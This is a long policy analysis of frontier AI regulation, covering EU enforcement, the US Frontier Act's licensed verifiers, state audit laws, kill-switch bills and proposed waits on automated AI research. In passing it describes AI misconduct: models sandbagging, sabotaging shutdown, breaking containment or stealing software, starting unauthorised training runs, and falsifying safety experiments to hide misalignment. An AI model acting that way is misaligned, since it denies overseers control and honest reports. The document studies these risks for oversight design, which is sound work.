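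If there is a threat of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach, the regulation on evaluations and proceedings lets the Commission order temporary measures before opening a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can also end a case early by making a developer's promises legally binding. Central enforcement should avoid some of the delays seen under EU privacy law, which relies on 27 national systems.

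Political pressure may matter as much as procedure, because most of the developers the AI Office would have to fine are American. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

### The burden on developers

The law firm Latham & Watkins objects that the code imposes extensive duties, including instructions for organising compliance and audits that may clash with how companies already assign responsibility. For example, a company can satisfy the code's governance rules by having a senior executive monitor risk, provided that person does not also run research or products. To comply this way, a company whose head of research has always made the safety decisions would have to give the monitoring job to someone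 else.

Asking for this change is reasonable, since the head of research has the most to lose from a delay. The code also gives smaller companies simpler reporting, and it exempts a model from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission said only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Those companies already test their models and write safety frameworks, so much of the extra cost comes from documenting that work for an official who may disagree with it.

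Latham & Watkins also complains that the code leaves some questions open, such as when an incident is serious enough to report. This gives companies some leeway but makes compliance harder to plan, and a company that would rather not report an incident can read the criteria narrowly.

### Models that never reach the European market

The act regulates models only once a developer places them on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. This seriously limits its coverage of automated AI research, which can happen entirely inside a company.

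The exclusion is narrower than it sounds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and signatories of the code promise to manage risk throughout a model's life. A company that has decided to sell a model in Europe therefore has good reason to start its assessments during training.

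These duties do not clearly cover a developer in California that trains a model to do AI research, uses it only there, and sells Europeans only the models that the research model helps to build. The Commission could argue that the research model is essential to those products, but no court has ruled on that argument. If it failed, the AI Office would learn about the research model only from reports on the models it helped to build. Those reports may arrive on the day of release or three weeks later, when the company could already have been relying on the research model for months.

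## Independent verification of developers' safety measures

The EU's AI Office has about 36 people to evaluate models from every leading developer that sells in Europe. Supporters of independent verification would give much of this work to private experts. Governments would license independent verification organizations (verifiers), and each of the largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. The main American proposal of this kind is the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

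### The case for licensed private experts

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that letting companies assess their own safety has a mixed record in other industries. They also doubt that publishing more information would be enough. For example, a developer can't safely publish exactly how its filters detect requests for help with a pathogen, because an attacker could use the description to get around them. But an outside expert could inspect the filters under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion, much as accountants do with a company's books.

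Government inspectors could also verify safety measures, but AI companies pay much better than government does, and agencies can take years to change their methods. A private verifier can offer higher salaries than government and replace a test as soon as newer models make it obsolete.

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed a version of this called regulatory markets. Government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target. The nonprofit Fathom later promoted the idea to American lawmakers under the name independent verification organizations.

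Independent verification works best when government can measure the outcome. Officials can count accidents at a factory, but a verifier could approve dangerous AI models for years before one of them caused a catastrophe. Officials therefore have to judge the verifier's methods as well as its results, which takes some of the expertise they were relying on the verifier to provide.

### Three tiers of developer

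Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act as H.R. 9925. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's auditing provisions would have expired after three years. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no such expiry date. It divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the ones below:

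- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the department and hire an outside auditor every year.
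- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has no such minimum. A developer whose framework fell short would risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day and a court order to comply.

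The bill also requires more incidents to be reported than California does. Developers would have to report loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, and unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials decided was below their threshold, would therefore be much more likely to qualify, although the bill does not define loss of control.

The annual auditor needs no licence and checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. The verifier could therefore find a framework inadequate even if the developer passed the audit by following it.

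### What a verifier would do

To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would correct a developer's failings, and how it would keep its methods current. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Once a developer hires the verifier, the process is as follows:

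1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to soften the official version after seeing it.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the under secretary a response that includes the verifier's opinion.

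The verifier has seven days to report new information that undermines an earlier approval, such as evidence that a model has an unexpected ability. If the verifier finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The bill does not directly require a developer to make the corrections its verifier recommends. It penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to respond, and leaves the under secretary to write rules on when corrections are mandatory. If those rules were weak, a developer could reply that it planned to do nothing, receive a critical opinion and carry on, unless the danger was imminent. The published criticism might worry its customers, but it would not force the developer to meet a safety standard.

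A verifier loses its licence if its plan was misleading, it seriously departs from the plan, its methods become obsolete or it is no longer independent. It also loses the licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the bill's standard, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their concerns in writing, but it could also produce long lists of minor recommendations written mainly to protect the verifier.

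Under the bill, a careless verifier would have little to fear from lawsuits, so nearly all the discipline would have to come from the threat of losing its licence. The bill protects verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues argue that some protection makes sense, provided it depends on good practice and avoids leaving a gap in liability. They point out that auditors' fees are small compared with the damage a frontier model could do, so unprotected auditors might refuse the riskiest clients.

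### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier must decide whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Here is an invented example. A model speeds up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year. Its verifier estimates that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people:

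expected deaths = 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year

The model saves 20 times as many people as it is expected to kill, so it passes the bill's test. It would keep passing until the chance of an epidemic reached 2% a year. If the law instead set a fixed limit of one in 100,000 a year on the chance of any event that kills a million people, the model would fail however many lives it saved, because its risk is 100 times that limit.

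The bill's test is attractive because banning this model would lead to 19,000 more deaths in an average year. Regulators accept dangerous side effects from cancer drugs for a similar reason. But a cancer patient chooses the drug and benefits from it, while many who died in the epidemic would never have used the model.

Verifiers also apply the test to one model at a time. If ten companies each ran a model like this, all ten could pass, and together they would create about a 1% chance of an epidemic every year. Their benefits might not add up in the same way, since several models could speed up the same research. The bill does not specify whether verifiers should subtract the benefits that other models would have provided anyway.

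Both rules require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably make. The bill's test also requires a forecast of the benefits. An AI safety expert has no special ability to predict medical progress, and would probably rely on figures from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic. A fixed limit on the risk of the worst harms, with benefits weighed against risks only below that limit, would at least prevent an optimistic forecast from justifying almost any danger.

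### Illinois and Anthropic's draft bill

Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state House 110–0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

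In June, Anthropic proposed a federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026). The framework calls for independent evaluation and for letting the government block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill, based on the framework, that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

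| | Frontier Act | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill | Law; audits start in 2028 | Unfinished draft |
| What outsiders check | Adequacy of safety measures (verifier); compliance with the framework (auditor) | Compliance with the act's framework and disclosure duties | The developer and its frontier models, periodically |
| Who approves them | Commerce licenses verifiers, but not auditors | No licence; auditors must show competence | Evaluators register with Commerce, but need no licence |
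| Payment | Auditors' pay cannot depend on results; regulations will cover verifiers' conflicts of interest | Developer can pay, but not according to results | Developer can pay, but not according to results |
| Warning of imminent danger | Verifier tells the commerce secretary within 72 hours | No special duty for auditors | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours |
| Main sanction | Fines of up to $1 million a day; the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A federal court can block a model at Commerce's request |

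Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois penalties. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the state would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. This objection is stronger against the Frontier Act than against SB 315, because an Illinois auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with its published promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which requires some judgment.

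SB 315 entitles state officials only to a redacted version of the audit report. If a developer blacks out too much, the officials are in much the same position as the public. Under the Frontier Act, federal officials could read the verifier's full report and the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's draft bill drew much more criticism. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act in some important ways. He warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. But he preferred the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information and liked that it specified continuing employment for auditors.

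The other main complaint concerned the power to block models. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list omits AI research automation, which was one of the four risks in Anthropic's June framework.

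Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, said Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would have to consider the harm to the developer from a block, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin concluded that the draft would protect people less than existing law does. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework and, in places, than state laws. Sacks, by contrast, argued that its lower threshold for frontier systems could hurt startups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reported.

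Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. In his statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the damage thresholds came from California law and that the company would reconsider them. He said it was also looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the most lenient evaluator. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt internal use and would require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems.

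Anthropic received an unexplained order in June, so it has good reason to fear an arbitrary one. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might limit the executive branch's emergency powers for that reason. But if Commerce must persuade a judge, it needs strong evidence from inside the company, and under this draft that evidence would come largely from an unlicensed evaluator the company chose. Putting a court in charge would be easier to defend if the draft also strengthened the evaluators.

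### What a rigorous audit needs

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer whose public chatbot is well controlled while its staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. They therefore want auditors to examine the company's other models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. They set out four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify:

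- **Level 1** takes weeks or a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test one system and mostly trust what the company tells them. They could find that a model writes working attack code, but would probably miss a dangerous model that nobody mentioned.
- **Level 2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff, and look for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly. They could discover that managers skipped a promised review before release.
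- **Level 3** lasts for years. Auditors can examine any model or decision, and follow the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large training run that it had not disclosed.
- **Level 4** is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. It involves unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, and could support a treaty between rival countries.

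Brundage and colleagues estimate that either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach level 1. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they openly acknowledge that little of it exists yet.

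The Frontier Act would require something close to level 3. Its verifier would work continuously and could demand access to any records, systems or staff that it reasonably needs. But the bill allows six months to write the licensing rules, and then up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the largest developers might not have needed a verifier until 2028.

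An audit can also go out of date quickly. A week after the auditors leave, a developer might give the model access to a new tool that makes it much more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each approval to specify the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change. The Frontier Act's seven-day reports serve a similar purpose, but only if the verifier learns of the change.

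### Too few verifiers, paid by their clients

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, thinks small specialist firms and large accounting firms can supply enough auditors. That is plausible if auditors only have to check whether a company followed its own plan. Judging whether safeguards would stop a model from sabotaging its successor takes much rarer skills, and many people with those skills work for AI companies or own shares in them.

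Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers and letting recent AI company employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. The Frontier Act allows verifiers to hire subcontractors but holds them to the same conflict-of-interest rules. If the under secretary made those rules strict, they could exclude the people who know most about frontier models, but loose rules might allow verifiers that have little independence in practice.

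The audits should be affordable. A company in the bill's top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI on average, and a $5 million audit would be about 0.15% of that. Deciding who should pay is harder. An auditor paid by the company knows that a harsh report may lose it next year's contract, even if its fee does not depend on the result.

Other professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. To stay under 15%, a verifier would need at least seven clients of similar size. The Frontier Act's sponsors expect it to cover only a handful of companies, so a specialist verifier would probably depend heavily on one or two of them. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and require outside payment for level 3. Congress could charge the developers a fee and have the under secretary assign each one a verifier,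 which would also end evaluator shopping.

### Protecting trade secrets

A verifier with access to several rival developers' models would know many secrets that each developer wanted to keep from the others. It would also be an attractive target for spies. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Companies considering a merger protect their secrets by letting a small team read confidential files in a secure room and keeping that team away from competitive decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on its monitored computers. The Frontier Act permits such restrictions if they are narrowly tailored to protect secrets, and requires the verifier's report to describe any serious limit on its access.

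Auditors also have to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software designed to protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works on frontier models, developers and verifiers will have to rely more on contracts and locked rooms. These can protect secrets reasonably well, so developers can address confidentiality by controlling access carefully and don't need to refuse it.

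### Review by government instead

Some people would rather give an American agency powers like those of the EU's AI Office, and enough staff to use them, because a public inspector doesn't need to win repeat contracts.

Private verifiers reduce the number of experts government needs, but the Frontier Act would still require officials who can tell when a verifier is wrong. These officials would have to judge every element of each verifier's plan, notice when its methods became obsolete, and understand an emergency referral well enough to act on it.

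Government review also has problems with independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would control the verifiers' licences. An administration that disliked a particular AI company could put pressure on its verifier, and one close to the company could tolerate a lenient verifier.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies. A similar body for AI could pay more than government does, repeat a sample of audits and withdraw accreditation from careless auditors, with government approving its standards. The Frontier Act includes a small part of this model by letting the under secretary order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. Regular checks like this, by people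 the developer did not hire, would do more for the system's credibility than another rule about conflicts of interest.

### Whether the bill would have barred the Fable 5 order

Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide.

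The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This definition could be broad, because a model can present a risk today even if any disaster is years away. The secretary also does not have to weigh the model's benefits. The model in the invented example might therefore satisfy its verifier and still be suspended.

An exclusivity clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law that expressly refers to this part of the act authorises the restriction. The developer could ask a court to strike down an order that broke this rule.

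Whether the clause would have stopped the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 depends on why the Commerce Department issued it. If officials feared that a jailbreak would soon help someone carry out a hugely destructive cyberattack, and the model was above the bill's compute threshold, they would have had to use the new procedure. If they mainly wanted to keep advanced technology from China, the clause would probably not have applied. The department's letter gave too little detail for outsiders to know its motive.

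An official who wanted to avoid the new procedure could therefore describe a safety concern as one about foreign access. The clause gives courts some room to question that description, since it covers any restriction that rests "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. But judges usually defer to the government on national security, and a developer would struggle to prove officials' true reasons.

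Even if the clause had applied, Commerce could have imposed much the same restriction through a provisional order, because the bill lets the secretary limit access for particular categories of people. Anthropic would have received a statement of the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. But courts generally could not review the order until it became final. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so they might well have ended before Anthropic got a decision from a hearing or a judge.

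Anthropic's own draft would reportedly stop any other federal agency from suspending a model. But Cimino says it would leave export controls in place, so it might not have prevented the June order either.

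## Government power to block models and slow automated AI research

Under the Frontier Act, a verifier would report on each of the largest developers at least every six months. That may be too slow if AI systems take over the work of building their successors. The technology blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to September 22, 2026, and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9, seven weeks later. If automation cut that gap to a week or two, the verifier's report would describe a model that the developer had already replaced many times.

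Supporters of stronger government powers conclude that officials need the power to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model, and to slow automated AI research if safety work falls behind. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to disclose every quarter how far they have automated AI research, and to report any material change within four business days. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups called for government safety standards and more examination of models before companies use them internally.

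### Three claims behind the argument

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has separately examined the argument's three claims: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, that full automation would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response.

IFP considers the claim about timing uncertain but finds evidence for it. Models are improving quickly at the programming that research requires and, less clearly, at deciding which experiments are worth running. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation of AI research will arrive by 2028. Researchers still disagree about whether automation has sped up AI progress so far. IFP thinks even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate, for instance if developers run short of useful data.

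The claim that automated AI research is dangerous rests mostly on scenarios, because there is little to measure yet. IFP worries about weaker human supervision of the research and about the speed of progress. If a jump in hacking ability like Claude Mythos Preview's came every week, defenders would have almost no time to repair their systems. A company whose internal models were far ahead of publicly available ones might also gain a great deal of economic power. IFP cannot say how likely any of this is, but it finds the risks plausible if progress accelerates, and serious enough to prepare for now.

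IFP's support for slowing down depends on how government does it. "Pacing", the usual word for a deliberate slowdown, is vague, so IFP proposes a definition. Government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into new applications or safety research. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP fears that without such a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

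None of IFP's 23 recommendations would let the government block a model or impose a delay. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, at least $84 million a year and building a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. One of IFP's criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

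That is a sensible way to prepare under uncertainty, but if the 2028 estimates are right, a Congress that waits for proof of acceleration before creating a power to slow research will probably create it too late. The EU needed two years to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Congress could instead create the power now and make its use depend on evidence.

### From a staff letter to a proposed law

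On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

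The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with different forecasts could sign it. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Pachocki soon went further, and *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

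In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available. He now believed an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

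Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that included China. Competition law can bar rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he therefore thought governments might need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

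His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns much of this into an outline for a federal law. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it, the law would apply only to frontier companies and contain five elements:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
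- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
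- An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds. Developers could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

This goes well beyond Anthropic's own draft bill, whose blocking power did not cover AI research automation. But the essay gives no values for the capability thresholds, and Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's leaders answered the same day by proposing an adjustable cap on how far AI may surpass people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that they did not explain what role government would play.

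### Safeguards to have ready beforehand

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds for automated research and the safeguards a developer should have in place before reaching each. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety groups.

| Threshold | Definition | Safeguards to have in place |
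|---|---|---|
| AI agents automate most internal research and engineering | Giving up the agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Staff fully understand how the company trains and tests its models and assures their safety; tools detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
| AI agents can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities | Within about a year, with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and only a handful of people with generic technical skills, agents could reach the ability to kill tens of millions or disrupt key government institutions | The company rapidly tells its home government about new catastrophic risks, including from internal models; its security can stop both well-funded attackers and its own AI systems from stealing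 its software |

Some companies may already have reached the first of these thresholds. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If AI accounts for most of that increase, giving it up would reduce code output far more than losing half the engineers. But a company can write much more code without learning much more from its experiments, and no company is going to lay off half its research staff to test whether it has reached the threshold.

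Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds communication tools, "not triggers for action", and they would make poor legal triggers. A court could not easily decide what a company's productivity would have been without AI. By the time anyone could show that agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within a year, officials would have very little time to respond. The safeguards are more useful to legislators because an inspector can check whether a company has them. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of these safeguards take more than two years to prepare, and add that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

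### The bills in Congress

The Frontier Act is the most developed bill that would let the government suspend training and internal use. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three other proposals address parts of the problem, and Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026.

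The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it after an incident, such as when a model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down or its unintended conduct killed at least ten people. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that any order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have a company disable a single capability. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

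However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and it would not cover a model that a company used only to build its successor. On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

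Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes the bill as part of a push for stronger federal oversight. In an interview with Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, Schatz argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate because all three sponsors are Democrats.

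Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. They argue that AI agents can launch cyberattacks without anyone noticing or intervening, as happened at Hugging Face. Their bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. A mandatory government review could use those guidelines as a standard, but they would not by themselves let anyone block a model. In mid-September, WLRN listed the bill as announced but not yet introduced.

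### What a 60 to 90 day wait would delay

A 90-day wait would not hold up the next model by 90 days, because researchers could carry on with the previous model in the meantime. They would lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/speed-up)

The speed-up is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. Suppose the speed-up is 1.5, so that building the next generation would take 180 days with the old model but 120 with the new one. If the company has to wait 90 days before using the new model, it does half the work with the old model during the wait and the other half with the new model in 60 days. The next generation arrives after 150 days, 30 days later than it would have without the wait.

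The table compares three waiting periods under two hypothetical speed-ups. The last column gives the maximum number of times a year that a finished model could help build the next one, however capable the models became.

| Wait | Delay per generation, speed-up of 1.5 | Delay per generation, speed-up of 5 | Maximum steps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 48 days | 6 |
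| 90 days | 30 days | 72 days | 4 |

The wait therefore delays progress only slightly if AI helps modestly with research, and much more if each model greatly accelerates the work. That suits a rule that Congress would have to write before knowing how fast automated research will go, but it also makes the wait a weak way to gain the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. At a speed-up of 1.5 and three generations a year, a 90-day wait would take about four years to delay progress by one year.

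Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calculates that it would gain humanity at most 84 days over six model generations. That figure assumes all progress stops during each wait, but older models would keep working, so the real gain would be smaller, perhaps a month at a speed-up of 1.5.

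### What evaluators would do in that time

Fourteen days would rarely be enough for even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. A period of 60 to 90 days would allow about one such audit. Evaluators already working inside the company could start sooner because they would know its systems and might have watched the model being trained.

Evaluators could spend the first weeks repeating the company's tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. They could then plant errors in a trial research project to see whether the model reports them, and have it attempt sabotage to see whether the company's monitors notice. The company would need the remaining weeks to repair whatever failed and have the evaluators test it again. Evaluators could also draw further checks from the safeguards of Clymer and colleagues, such as whether staff can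 explain how the company produced its training data and whether its computing records show unauthorised work.

The exemption for safety work would sensibly let a better model look for flaws in monitoring software, but it would also let a model start on safety experiments the day its training ended. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent might falsify such experiments to hide its own misalignment. Evaluators would have to examine that work first, or the law could postpone it until the model had passed some basic tests.

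Evaluators also need the access that the companies promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are not providing fully employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. In Amodei's outline, the wait ends after the set period unless an agency extends it, so an agency without the staff to read the evaluators' findings in time would in effect approve every model.

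### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that the company is using it to improve security and alignment. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

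According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic acknowledged in June that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one. Häggström rejects this as an excuse for continuing. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. His argument is strongest for a company that is clearly in the lead, because nobody else would reach the danger as soon. If a rival is a few weeks behind, the company's delay gains the world only those weeks, unless it also persuades others to stop.

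Even rival labs that favour a slowdown have reason to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. After Anthropic's June proposal, one sceptic told Scientific American that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September, but his endorsement does not commit his company to slowing down, whereas a wait required by law would bind both his company and Anthropic.

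American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. In the example with a 90-day wait and a speed-up of 1.5, American companies would lose about 73 days of progress a year. A six-month lead would last roughly two and a half years if Chinese developers otherwise kept pace. That would leave some time to negotiate an agreement with China, though a larger speed-up would use up the lead sooner.

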